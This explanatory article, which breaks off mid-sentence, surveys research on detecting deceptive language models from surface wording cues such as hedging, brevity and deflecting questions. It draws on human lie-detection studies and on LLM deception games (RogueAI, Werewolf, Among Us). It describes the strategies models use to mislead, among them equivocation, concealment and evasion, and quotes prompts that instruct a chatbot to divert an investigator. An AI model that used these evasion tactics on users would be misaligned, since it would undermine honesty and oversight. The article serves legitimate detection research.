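# Detecting deceptive language models from their wording: hedging, short answers and withheld help

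## What counts as a deceptive answer, and what research on human liars suggests

Verbal deception detection is the attempt to tell from the words of a statement alone whether its author is trying to mislead. Psychologists have studied it with police interviews in mind, and computer scientists have automated it to catch fake online reviews, among other things. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that is trying to mislead its user might say less than an honest one, answer questions less directly, or hedge more, using phrases such as "perhaps" or "I think" that weaken its commitment to a claim. These would be surface cues, features of a text that a person or a program can count or rate without knowing whether its claims are true.

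The expectation that liars word their statements differently from people telling the truth comes from research on humans. It depends on a definition of deception that takes some care to apply to a language model.

### Deception, error and pretence

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe, or keep believing, something the speaker thinks is false. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, adapt a definition like this from psychology to language models. The attempt need not succeed, and the statement itself can be true. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, describe a person who deceives by writing that the Earth revolves around the Sun, without believing it, in order to appear informed.

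Suppose a prospective tenant asks a letting agency's chatbot whether a flat has ever flooded. The chatbot can consult the agency's file, which records a flood in March. An honest reply would be "Yes, in March, and the owner replaced the floor afterwards." If the file left out the flood and the chatbot replied "No, it has never flooded," the reply would be mistaken. If the file recorded the flood and the chatbot, with the goal of signing tenants, gave the same reply, it would be deceptive. A reader would need the file to tell these two cases apart. Wording can therefore help only if, over many replies, deceivers tend to phrase their answers differently from honest speakers.

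Researchers call it a hallucination when a model fluently states something false and has no better information to hold back. Wu and colleagues distinguish hallucination from deception by how consistent a model's answers are. A hallucinating model gives the same wrong answer however the question is asked, and a guessing model varies without pattern. A deceptive model answers correctly in one setting and falsely in another, where the false answer serves some goal. In their example, a model names Intel as the developer of the first commercial microprocessor but switches to AMD when the user mentions being a loyal AMD customer.

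That example is also a case of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear, which only partly overlaps with deception. The model is deceiving the user if it still treats Intel as the right answer and says AMD to please them. If the user's remark has changed the model's own estimate, its answer is unreliable but not deceptive. Openly playing a part is easier to rule out as deception. A chatbot that speaks as a pirate on request says many false things that nobody is supposed to believe. A game with hidden traitors can still involve deception, because the players know that someone is lying but not who, and each lie can create a false belief.

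All this assumes that we can tell what a model "takes to be false". Wu and colleagues infer it from the model's answers. They give a model a list of invented people and who can contact whom, ask whether a message could get from one person to another along a long chain, and then ask a shorter question about part of the same chain. Their behaviour score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right in the same conversation. Difficulty alone would also produce that pattern, so they add an intention score. They divide the model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" by its accuracy on equally hard questions whose right answer is "no", and take the logarithm. They also use reversed versions of the questions to cancel any simple bias towards the word "yes". Across 16 models, both scores tended to rise with difficulty, and the researchers take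 high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

A model that loses track in a long chain and falls back on a habitual guess would score high on both measures without trying to mislead anyone, so calling this a lie detector may be premature. Experiments provide stronger evidence of deception when the relevant fact is in the model's instructions, where the researchers can see it.

### How models mislead, and how researchers get them to

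Interpersonal deception theory, an account of how liars manage a conversation as it unfolds, describes three strategies. Falsification is saying something the speaker believes is false, such as the denial of the flood. Concealment is leaving out a relevant fact, as in "The floor is new and in excellent condition." Equivocation is misleading with vague or non-committal language without stating a falsehood, as in "Older buildings can have the odd bit of damp." A count of hedges might pick up the equivocation. The concealing answer contains no hedge, though it gives the tenant less information than an honest one would, and the wording of the denial may give no sign that it is false.

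Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for these strategies in 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us*, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players, the crewmates, before the crewmates vote them out. Copies of Llama 3.2 played every part, and another model, Gemini, labelled what they said. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the utterances labelled deceptive, compared with 2.2% for falsification and 0.7% for concealment. The rest were unclassified or missing. The labels probably miss a good deal of concealment, since a remark does not show what it omits. They may also exaggerate equivocation, which was the most common label for impostors and crewmates alike. This suggests that Gemini also applied it to vague remarks by honest crewmates.

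Researchers obtain deception from models in four ways:

- **Instructed deception:** the model's instructions demand it. The letting agency tells its chatbot to deny the flood.
- **Licensed deception:** the instructions permit misleading answers but do not require them.
- **Emergent deception:** it arises from goals or pressure in the situation, without a request for falsehood. The chatbot's instructions might say only that it must sign a tenant today. *Among Us* belongs here, although the rules of such a game come close to a licence.
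- **Trained-in deception:** researchers train a model further on chosen examples until it has a known bad trait, such as lying about one subject. They call the result a model organism and test detectors on it.

If a model is instructed to mislead by staying vague, counting vague words in its answers mainly shows that it follows instructions.

When researchers assign one of two chatbots to deceive and then question both, they can give each answer a role label based on which chatbot gave it. They can't tell from this label whether a particular answer is deceptive, because the deceiver may still answer most questions truthfully. Studies of people have the same weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on the automatic detection of human lies. In 38% of them, the researchers had clearly defined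 the truthful and deceptive conditions but could not verify individual statements. Only 12% used tasks that allowed full verification, such as describing an object or a video.

### Why human lies might sound different

Four theories led researchers to expect verbal cues when people lie, including the cognitive load and distancing accounts. According to the cognitive load account, lying takes effort because a liar has to invent a story and keep it free of contradictions, and short, simple statements make that easier. On the distancing account, liars protect themselves by avoiding "I" and "me" to distance themselves from the lie, and by using indirect language to limit their accountability.

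Reality monitoring began as a theory of memory. It holds that experience leaves traces of sights, sounds, places and times that imagination does not, so an account of a real event should contain more of these details. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) adds that, under this theory, truthful accounts should also contain fewer words about thinking. The verifiability approach instead assumes that liars choose details strategically. They know that someone could check a name or a time, so they leave it out and may substitute generalities or irrelevant details.

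| Theory | Length | Pronouns | Detail | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Shorter, simpler statements | No direct prediction | Fewer distinctions using "but" or "except" | No direct prediction |
| Distancing | No direct prediction | Fewer "I" and "me", more "he" and "they" | No direct prediction | More |
| Reality monitoring | Simpler descriptions | No direct prediction | Fewer sights, sounds, places and times | More words about thinking, which can include "I think" |
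| Verifiable detail | Unclear, since padding can replace facts | No direct prediction | Fewer facts that someone could check | More vague language |

According to the list of cues that Velutharambath and colleagues compiled from earlier work, liars use more words like "possibly" and "maybe", but also more words like "definitely" and "absolutely". A researcher who accepts either pattern as a sign of lying will therefore often find one.

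### What the studies of people found

People are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they would call 57% of statements true if half were lies.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives two possible reasons why people fail to detect lies. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, or the cues may be too weak to help. Hartwig and Bond cite a 2003 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Bella DePaulo and colleagues for the finding that differences in behaviour between liars and truth-tellers are "minute at best". According to Pfründer and colleagues, Hartwig and Bond's own analysis found that judges mostly used valid cues but failed because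 those cues carried little information. If so, training judges better would help only a little.

In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues used a word-counting program to analyze five samples of true and false stories. It classified 67% of speakers correctly when the topic stayed the same. In their data, liars used fewer words such as "but" and "except" and more motion words such as "walk" and "go", which fits the cognitive load account.

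The results were different for conversation. Hancock and colleagues (2008), in *On Lying and Being Lied To*, analysed 242 transcripts of pairs communicating by text. Liars used more words than truth-tellers, including more words about seeing and touching. They also used fewer pronouns referring to themselves, as the distancing account predicts, but their longer messages and greater sensory detail contradicted the other theories. This result deserves some weight here because a typed exchange between two parties is closer to a chatbot session than a story told to nobody in particular.

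A single cue gives little help even when it points in the right direction. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Valerie Hauch and colleagues, which found an average effect of *g* = 0.26 for cues counted by computer. Here *g* is the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller, in standard deviations. For equal numbers of lies and truths, this converts to an accuracy of Φ(*g*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives Φ(0.13), or 55.2%. Counting verifiable details does somewhat better, with *g* = 0.49 and an accuracy of 59.7%.

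Even these figures may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a simulation study of the published research, found that small studies and the tendency to publish only positive results could have inflated many reported effects. According to Brennen and Magnussen (2022) in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, researchers agree that nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue to lying that people can detect.

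Combining cues works better. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 computer models across 97 datasets and estimated a mean accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Manual methods that score many features of a statement reach about 70%, and the researchers suggest a ceiling of 70% to 75% for the whole field. Newer technology has hardly improved accuracy. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, did slightly worse as detectors than simple statistical classifiers.

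I find the average less informative than the spread behind it.

Predicted accuracy was 62% for experiments run in person and 80.5% for those run online, and it fell by 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset. About a quarter of the reports used one family of review collections in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from paid crowdworkers, so a classifier could score well by telling the two sources apart. Loconte and colleagues excluded deception by language models, so all of the lies were human.

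### Which theories could apply to a language model

A language model has instructions, training that discourages falsehood, and a limited context (the amount of text it can consider at once). Unlike a human liar, it has no fear of discovery and no lived past. These differences affect some of the four theories more than others.

Cognitive load is a much weaker reason to expect short answers from a deceptive model than from a human liar. A standard model uses about as much computation per word whether a sentence is true or false, so the effort of lying gives it no obvious reason to be brief. A false story still has to agree with everything the model said earlier, which becomes harder once the start of a long conversation has dropped out of the context, but that difficulty is more likely to cause a contradiction than a shorter answer.

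Distancing, such as avoiding "I", is a doubtful sign of deception for a similar reason. A chatbot answering questions about a flat has little occasion to say "I", whether or not it is honest. It could still reproduce an evasive person's phrasing without any feeling behind it, because it has learned from human text that includes lies.

Reality monitoring fares worst, and there is some direct evidence for this. Pfründer and colleagues asked people and the model Llama 3.3 to rewrite personal stories so that a deception classifier would reverse its verdict. People adjusted their wording to the goal. Their scores on a reality monitoring measure rose by 0.81 when they made lies sound true and fell by 2.96 when they made truths sound false. The model's scores rose in both cases, by 2.26 and 2.57. The classifier judged 90.6% of the model's rewritten lies to be true, but only 4.2% of its rewritten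 truths to be false. For people, both figures were about 52%. The study tested only one model, without special training for the task, and rewriting another person's story differs from misleading a user. Still, if a model's ordinary prose already has the features of a truthful human account, a detector built on human lies will tend to classify the model's lies as true.

The verifiability approach carries over best to language models because it doesn't depend on emotion or memory. Any speaker who wants a listener to keep believing something false has a reason to avoid facts the listener could check. This suggests comparing a chatbot's answers by how much usable information they contain rather than by length.

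Safety training may make language models vague for a reason that has no close human counterpart. Milkowski and Weninger argue that this training penalises outright falsehood but rarely penalises equivocation and concealment, and may even reward them, so a model with a reason to mislead equivocates or conceals instead of lying outright. The results of their games fit this explanation but do not test it, because the games did not compare a model before and after safety training. The same training could also make honest answers more guarded, and hedging would then do little to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones.

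## A test with one honest and one deceptive chatbot

Researchers can test whether a deceptive chatbot words its answers differently by having one model play both an honest suspect and a lying one and comparing the answers. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) did this in *RogueAI*, using a detective game for visitors to an Italian science festival. They concluded that the deceptive chatbot had a linguistic signature of "differential helpfulness, brevity, hedging". Differential helpfulness means that one speaker gives less usable information than another when answering comparable questions.

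A simple statistical model identified the deceiver from its wording in about three-quarters of the games, while the human players did only slightly better than guessing. However, the researchers had given the two chatbots different instructions on how to answer questions as well as on whether they could lie, so some of the difference in their wording may come from the instructions on answering.

### How the game works

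The player acts as a detective and questions two chatbots, IA-1 and IA-2 (IA is the Italian abbreviation for AI), about an incident. The player knows that exactly one is deceptive and can ask each up to four questions, in any order, before choosing one to "shut off". The game then reveals their roles. Both chatbots run on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, with the same settings. Neither has access to the other's conversation, so they cannot adapt to each other.

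The test has three scenarios. In the email scenario, someone has sent an insulting message from a science festival's account, and the suspects are two chatbots that handle the festival's communications. The deceptive one sent the message, while the honest one was busy with routine checks. In the bank scenario, someone has stolen a university's banking passwords and bought the parts for a small supercomputer. The deceptive chatbot did it during a malfunction that freed it from supervision. A different malfunction had shut down the honest one at the time, and it finds this embarrassing, so it also has something to hide. In the superhero scenario, the deceptive chatbot plays Omnicron, a villain who has stolen research data and is posing as the hero Sentinel. The honest one plays the real Sentinel.

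Candussio and colleagues describe the deceptive chatbot as "permitted, not required, to lie", which makes this licensed deception. They contrast it with the old riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A traveller can solve that riddle with one question because the liar is predictable. The deceptive chatbot can mix truth and lies, so the player has to look for a pattern over several answers.

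The game ran for three days on a shared computer, and players had no training beyond the rules. The festival was very probably Trieste Next, where the University of Trieste scheduled a "Rogue AI" stand for 26 to 28 September 2025. People started 467 games and finished 415. Most of the unfinished games ended after one question or none.

### How well the players did

Players picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of the 415 games, or 56.6%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

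0.566 ± 1.96 × √(0.566 × 0.434 / 415) = 0.566 ± 0.048,

or 51.9% to 61.4%. This excludes 50%, so the players as a group did better than guessing, though not by much. The formula assumes that the games are independent. People could play more than once, in which case the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Bond and DePaulo's judges did about as well with human lies, at 54%, but they considered one statement at a time and had no second suspect for comparison.

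Players were right in 59.9% of the 147 games in the email scenario, 55.4% of the 83 in the bank scenario and 46.7% of the 92 in the superhero scenario. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the superhero games were harder because the deceiver was keeping up a false identity as well as a false alibi. That is plausible, but the differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). These figures cover only 322 games, because the other 93 had no identified scenario. The totals imply that players were right in 58 of those 93, or 62.4%, which is better than in any named scenario.

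Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Nor did any of the strategies that the researchers looked for in the transcripts:

| Strategy | Share of games | Correct in these games | Correct in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing a chatbot directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asking about a specific fact, such as a time or an access log | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
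| Asking what the other chatbot would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Players' most common approach was to ask both chatbots nearly the same questions. In 64.8% of games, more than 40% of the questions closely matched one put to the other chatbot. The average overlap was almost the same in games that players won (0.56) and lost (0.52), although asking similar questions should make the chatbots easier to compare.

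Players who accused a chatbot tended to do worse, though the difference may be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.06). Candussio and colleagues think that these players had often made up their minds already, and that the accusation gave the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly. Players may also have resorted to accusations when they had no better idea.

The failure of factual questions is less surprising, because both chatbots had the same case file and the player had no logs or witnesses to check an alibi against. The hypothetical question comes from the riddle of the two guards. It works there because one guard always lies and each knows how the other behaves, but neither condition holds in this game.

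### How the answers differed

The researchers gave every answer a role label and compared the averages:

| Average per answer | Honest | Deceptive | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 | < 0.001 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% | < 0.001 |
| Hedges | 0.19 | 0.36 | < 0.001 |
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 | < 0.001 |
| Ellipses ("...") | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.074 |

The clearest difference is that the deceptive chatbot asked the detective three times as many questions as the honest one, which Candussio and colleagues interpret as deflection. It also hedged almost twice as often, although 70% of its answers contained no hedge. The chatbots' answers differed in length by only 4.4 words, or 6%, which a player would be unlikely to notice.

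The paper is unclear about how many answers these averages cover. It gives 1,876 turns for the completed games in one place and 2,269 labelled answers from the same games in another, without explaining the difference. The larger figure is probably right, because the paper also gives a mean of 5.5 questions per game, which comes to about 2,280 over 415 games.

Candussio and colleagues calculate the *p*-values as if every answer were an independent observation. They acknowledge that this isn't quite right, since answers from the same game share a player and a scenario. The hedging result would remain significant after a correction. Each chatbot gave about 2.7 answers per game, so even if all of a chatbot's answers in a game carried the same information, the standard errors would grow only by a factor of about √2.7, or 1.65. The difference in the share of answers with a hedge would then shrink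 from about 7.5 standard errors to 4.6. The difference in length is less secure, because a *p*-value just below 0.001 would rise to about 0.05. This correction would not address the small number of scripts. All the answers come from three pairs of prompts, and more games with the same prompts could not show whether a fourth pair would give the same result.

Another problem is the choice of phrases counted as hedges. The researchers used a lexicon, a fixed list of 19 Italian words and phrases such as "forse" (perhaps) and "probabilmente" (probably). Some entries do more than soften a claim. "Non ricordo" means "I don't remember", which a suspect can use to avoid answering. "Non ne sono" is presumably meant to catch "non ne sono sicuro" (I'm not sure of it), but it also matches "non ne sono responsabile" (I'm not responsible for it), which is a flat denial. "Non ricordo esattamente" (I don't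 remember exactly) counts as two hedges because the shorter phrase is also on the list. The gap between 16.6% and 29.8% may therefore reflect a mixture of uncertainty, claimed forgetfulness and plain denial, and the paper has no breakdown by phrase to separate them.

The researchers inferred helpfulness, the first item in the signature, but never scored it. A slightly shorter answer can contain just as much information, and answering the detective with a question can be a reasonable way to ask for clarification. Their only example comes from outside the festival data, in a separate mode of the game where players invent a scenario with help from another model. When the player asked about Count Cagliostro, a suspect in a theft, one chatbot talked vaguely about academic tensions, while the other called him a prime suspect and gave specific reasons.

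One answer in the paper is evasive without triggering these counts. In the bank scenario, a detective asked IA-1 what it was doing at the time of the incident. IA-1 described its usual evening routines, said it had been busy with user requests on "the typical quiet evening of a digital assistant", and offered to explain how it normally operates. The paper doesn't label IA-1's role, but the honest chatbot had shut down by then, so IA-1 was almost certainly the deceiver. In English translation, the answer is 71 words long and has no hedges or question marks.

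### How the classifier found the deceiver

Candussio and colleagues then tested whether the cues together could identify the deceptive chatbot. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

*P*(IA-1 is deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)).

The measurements *x* were each chatbot's average number of words, hedges, question marks and ellipses, and the difference between the two chatbots on each. The researchers split the games into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The model was right 75.6% of the time, give or take 4.2 percentage points.

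The weights on the differences were 1.33 for question marks, 0.96 for hedges, 0.78 for ellipses and −0.61 for words. The negative sign means that fewer words point to deception. The weights are comparable only if all the cues were on a common scale. The paper doesn't state this, but it seems likely, since a weight of −0.61 for every single word would outweigh the other cues. If so, an increase of one standard deviation in the difference in question marks multiplies the odds that IA-1 is the deceiver by e^1.33, or about 3.8. For hedges the factor is 2.6.

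The ranking of the cues is only approximate. Each difference can be calculated from two averages that are also in the model, so the fitting procedure can divide the weight among the three in many ways. Ellipses rank above word count even though they hardly ever appear, which suggests that a few unusual games influenced their weight.

The comparison favours the classifier, so it doesn't show that people miss an obvious signal. The classifier trained on about 330 games labelled with the correct answers, all from the same three scenarios, whereas a first-time player had seen none. Players who had studied some solved games might also have learned to watch for questions.

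Picking the chatbot with fewer words, a rule that needs no training, did much worse. It was right 60.8% of the time, only about four points better than the players. The researchers also chose this rule after seeing in the data which role wrote less.

Both figures are for paired comparisons, in which exactly one of the two speakers is deceptive. With a single chatbot there is no second set of answers to compare, so the same cues would give the right verdict on one conversation less than 75.6% of the time.

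### What the researchers told the chatbots to do

The paper's appendix prints the system prompts, the hidden instructions that each chatbot receives before the conversation. Some of them are the same for both roles. Each chatbot learns that the one found guilty "will be permanently shut off" and that its survival depends on convincing the detective, so even the honest one has a reason to be persuasive. Both also have to answer in a single paragraph and be concise. The rest of the instructions differ by role:

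| Scenario | Honest chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Explain any omission. Be transparent. | If asked how it sent the email, "divert without giving a direct answer". |
| Bank | Make clear the reason for any omission. Mention the shutdown only if the detective asks about that time. | If asked what it was doing at 9 p.m., divert "without directly lying". |
| Superhero | Explain why anything it leaves out is sensitive. Help the detective expose Omnicron. | If asked what it was doing at the time of the breach, divert without a direct answer. |

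So the deceptive chatbot was allowed to lie but instructed to evade. In the bank and superhero scenarios, it was instructed to evade the most natural question a detective could ask, which is where the suspect was at the time. The deceptive prompts also allowed more general diversion. In the email scenario, for example, the chatbot was told to mislead or divert the investigation "when necessary".

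This could account for much of the signature. Question marks were the strongest cue, and asking the detective something in return is an easy way to divert a question. The honest chatbot's answers could also be longer partly because it was following its instructions, since explaining an omission takes extra words.

The prompts create differences in helpfulness even more directly. In the superhero scenario, only the honest chatbot has helping the detective as a stated objective. In the email and bank scenarios, the honest chatbot is told that the crime would have taken exactly half an hour, which is useful to an investigator. According to the paper's main text, both chatbots know this in the email scenario, but only the honest chatbot's prompt includes it. The honest chatbot could therefore be more informative simply because it had more information.

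A single line of instruction can also make a large difference to how GPT-4.1 behaves. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-4.1*, the model follows instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", and one clear sentence is almost always enough to correct its behaviour.

Hedging is harder to explain this way. None of the prompts mentions uncertainty, and the researchers told the deceptive chatbots to seem cooperative, which should, if anything, have made them sound more like the honest ones. Hedging could still be a side effect of the instruction to divert, because "I don't remember exactly" is one way to avoid a direct answer. But despite the problems with the lexicon, hedging is the part of the signature most likely to reflect deception itself.

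Candussio and colleagues don't address this objection. They emphasise that the deceptive chatbot decides for itself when to lie. They also argue that any difference between the chatbots "reflects role conditioning alone", because neither can see the other's conversations. That may be so, but the role conditioning includes the instruction to divert. Elsewhere they describe the deceptive chatbot as "explicitly mandated to deceive", which is hard to reconcile with "permitted, not required".

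They allow that the gap between the players and the classifier may be "a property of this specific setup". They mention the choice of model, the limit on questions, the separation of the two chatbots and the lack of any instruction to pay attention to style, but not the wording of the prompts. They also warn that the results come from one model, one language, three scenarios and a festival crowd whose experience with chatbots they did not know.

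The source of the cues matters because a chatbot outside a game may deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that classifiers using a model's internal states worked less well when trained on instructed deception and tested on uninstructed deception than the other way around.

### A control for the instructions

Researchers could settle much of this by giving both chatbots the same instructions on tone, length, omissions and how to handle unwelcome questions. Each would also receive a private account of its evening, equally long and with the same number of specific details. One account would include the crime, and only the chatbot given that account would be allowed to say false things. If that chatbot still hedged more and asked more questions, the instruction to divert could not be the reason.

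Existing work has not quite separated the effect of a speaker's goal from the effect of its identity. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) held the model and the preceding conversation fixed but changed the speaker's identity and goal together.

Two more versions would help identify the cause. One is an honest chatbot instructed to change the subject without lying, for instance whenever the detective in the bank scenario asks about its shutdown. If it asked as many questions as the original deceiver, the extra question marks would come from the instruction. The other is a guilty chatbot that has to tell the truth. If it hedged as much as a guilty chatbot with permission to lie, the hedging would come from having something to hide rather than from lying.

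The researchers could do all of this without a festival by asking every version the same fixed set of questions from the original games. If hedging differed as much as it did in those games, about 160 independent answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference half that size, they would need about 570 answers from each version to have the same chance.

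A chatbot that has permission to lie but no instruction to evade might simply confess. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance. In its games, four models chose between four rooms, three with food and one that deducted points, and one model was privately told which room to avoid. That model was given no deceptive role or instruction to mislead, but it behaved deceptively in 73% of games, under a broad definition that includes staying silent about the danger. The rate varied from 6% to 100% between models, and GPT-4.1 was not one of the eight tested. Anyone running the control would therefore have to check the answers against the private accounts first, to confirm that the supposed deceiver had misled anyone.

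## Counting hedges and expressions of certainty

In the detective game, the chatbots' instructions explain hedging less well than they explain the other cues, so hedging is worth checking in other settings. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues analysed thousands of speeches by language models playing Werewolf in Chinese. In this game, a few players are secretly wolves and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. The wolves hedged more than comparable villagers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is so small that, given one speech from a wolf and one from a villager, guessing that the one with more hedging is the wolf's would be right only about 51% of the time.

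### From a word list to a score

A hedge count depends on the word list, and researchers' lists differ a great deal. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly a hundred English expressions from a list by the linguist Ken Hyland, including "perhaps" and "in my opinion", but also "about", "should" and "would". The list in *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how models respond to counterarguments, includes "but", "while" and "however", which mark contrast rather than doubt. Newman and colleagues found that human liars used fewer words such as "but", so a count based on this list could show truthful people hedging more than liars.

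A longer list of hedges is not necessarily better. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of AI-drafted medical notes, merged two existing lists into one of 536 terms and had three reviewers check it. The reviewers judged that more than a quarter of the terms were not hedges, labelling 104 as neutral and another 46, such as "definitely" and "always", as making a statement more certain.

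The counting program also needs a rule for what counts as a match. If it searches for strings of letters, it will find "though" inside "thought". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by matching whole words. It also ignores a match if "not", "no" or a similar word appears within the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as an expression of certainty. But the same rule would discard the hedge in "No, it may have been the neighbours."

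Longer answers have room for more hedges, so researchers usually divide by the number of words:

hedges per 100 words = 100 × hits / words.

Suppose the letting agency's chatbot says: "You asked about damp: the flat may have had a problem in March, but the owner has probably fixed it." This answer has 20 words, and three of the lists give these results:

| List | Hits | Per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
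| Hyland's, as used by Liu and colleagues | about, may, probably | 15 |
| *Who Flips?* | may, but | 10 |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | may, probably | 10 |

The "about" on Hyland's list is a false hit because here it introduces the subject. It would be a hedge in "about half the floor", where it makes the claim less exact. Without the false hit, the score falls from 15 to 10. The list in *Who Flips?* also gives 10, but only because it wrongly counts "but" and misses "probably", and the two errors cancel out. A search that ignores capitalization would also count the month "May" as the hedge "may". One hit in a 20-word answer adds five points, so scores for single answers are very coarse and researchers average over many answers.

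Whether a phrase is a hedge can depend on context, which matching whole words doesn't account for. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, point out that "I think" often softens a claim but may not do so in reply to "So what do *you* think?" They marked the hedges by hand in 63 spoken retellings of Roadrunner cartoons and tested whether language models could find them. GPT-4o, given three examples, found 85% of the hedges, but 39% of what it marked was wrong. BERT, a much smaller model trained on the marked retellings, found 93%, and only 12% of what it marked was wrong. Newer models may well do better, but anyone can repeat a count made with a fixed list and get the same number.

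### Wolves and villagers

Cui and colleagues used 150 games from an online competition between 12 language models. Each game has 12 players. Four are wolves, including a wolf king who can shoot another player when he dies. Four are ordinary villagers, and the other four are a witch, a hunter, a guard and a seer, who learns each night whether one player is a wolf. The wolves, who know each other's roles, choose someone to kill each night. During the day, the players make speeches and vote to remove a suspect.

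After filtering, 5,404 public speeches remained. The researchers compared the 1,394 by ordinary wolves with the 1,791 by ordinary villagers. Comparing all wolves with everyone else would have mixed the effect of being a wolf with the effect of having a special role, since a seer, for example, has inspections to report, unlike an ordinary villager. The researchers left out the wolf king because it often pretends to have a special role. Ordinary wolves sometimes do this too, but their speeches were kept.

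The two groups still differ in more than honesty, because wolves know who their teammates are and the two sides have opposite goals. Nobody checked whether individual statements were true, so "wolf" only describes a player's role, as "deceptive" does in the detective game.

The researchers scored every speech with Chinese word lists for 12 categories, in which hedging, uncertainty and certainty are separate. They fixed the lists before analysing this competition. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program first divided each speech into words. The score is

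*S* = 100 × (*T* + *P*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of words, *T* is the number of words that contain an expression from the list, and *P* is the number of times that expressions of three or more characters appear in the text. A long expression can count in both *T* and *P*, so the score is a weighted count rather than a plain number of hedges per 100 words.

Some models hedge more than others whatever their role, and scores may also vary with length. To allow for both, the researchers fitted this equation to each category:

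*Y* = *a* + *βW* + *λL* + *ε*.

*Y* is the score of a speech, *W* is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a villager, *L* is the speech's length in characters, and *ε* is the part of the score that the equation doesn't explain. Each of the 12 models has its own starting level *a*. The coefficient *β* therefore estimates how much higher a model scores as a wolf than as a villager in speeches of equal length. The adjustment for length is imperfect because the platform cut speeches off at 240 characters, and 1,199 of the 5,404 speeches had at least 235.

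Players in the same game respond to each other's speeches, so the speeches aren't independent observations. Cui and colleagues clustered their standard errors by game, which allows for this dependence.

The results for six of the 12 categories were:

| Category | *β* | 95% interval | *r* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | +0.059 | 0.025 to 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.511 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 | 0.031 to 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.512 |
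| Certainty | +0.074 | 0.020 to 0.128 | 0.042 | 0.521 |
| References to others | +0.147 | 0.107 to 0.187 | 0.094 | 0.547 |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 | 0.108 to 0.169 | 0.145 | 0.573 |
| Aggression | −0.122 | −0.176 to −0.068 | −0.113 | 0.444 |

All six differences are statistically significant after correcting for testing 12 categories. The hedging coefficient was +0.065 with the wolf king and the special roles included, so leaving them out changed it little.

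Wolves used more words of both certainty and doubt than villagers did. These averages don't show that wolves contradicted themselves within a speech. A wolf might sound sure that an innocent player is guilty and unsure about a teammate. The extra hedging is more surprising, because villagers know only their own roles, and that uncertainty alone should have made them hedge more.

### A significant difference that barely helps

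A coefficient of 0.059 means 0.059 extra hits per 100 words, or one in about 1,700 words. If a full-length speech has roughly 150 words, a wolf produces one more hit than a villager about every 11 speeches.

The last two columns of the table describe how well each score separates the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wolf speech scores higher than a randomly chosen villager speech, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The rank-biserial correlation *r* is the share of such pairs in which the wolf scores higher, minus the share in which the villager does. The two are related by

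*r* = 2 × AUC − 1,

so the AUC for hedging is (0.022 + 1)/2 = 0.511. In 1,000 pairs, choosing the speech with the higher hedging score would find the wolf about 511 times, compared with 500 for tossing a coin. This uses scores without the adjustment for model and length. A detector that allowed for how much each model usually hedges might do slightly better.

A small difference can be statistically significant if it is measured precisely enough. The standard error for hedging is about 0.017, which puts the coefficient 3.4 standard errors from zero. With a quarter as many games, the standard error would be about twice as large, and the same coefficient would no longer be significant. The AUC would still be around 0.511, because the number of games doesn't affect how easy the wolves are to spot.

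Using more speeches from the same player should help, because chance variation averages out. Cui and colleagues tested this with emotional intensification, the category that separated the groups best. The AUC rose from 0.559 for a player's first speech to 0.586 for the first two and 0.642 for the first three. Not everyone speaks three times, so these figures cover different sets of players, and Cui and colleagues caution that the extra speeches may not fully explain the rise.

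A rough calculation supports their caution. If scores follow a normal distribution and speeches are independent, averaging *k* of them raises the AUC to

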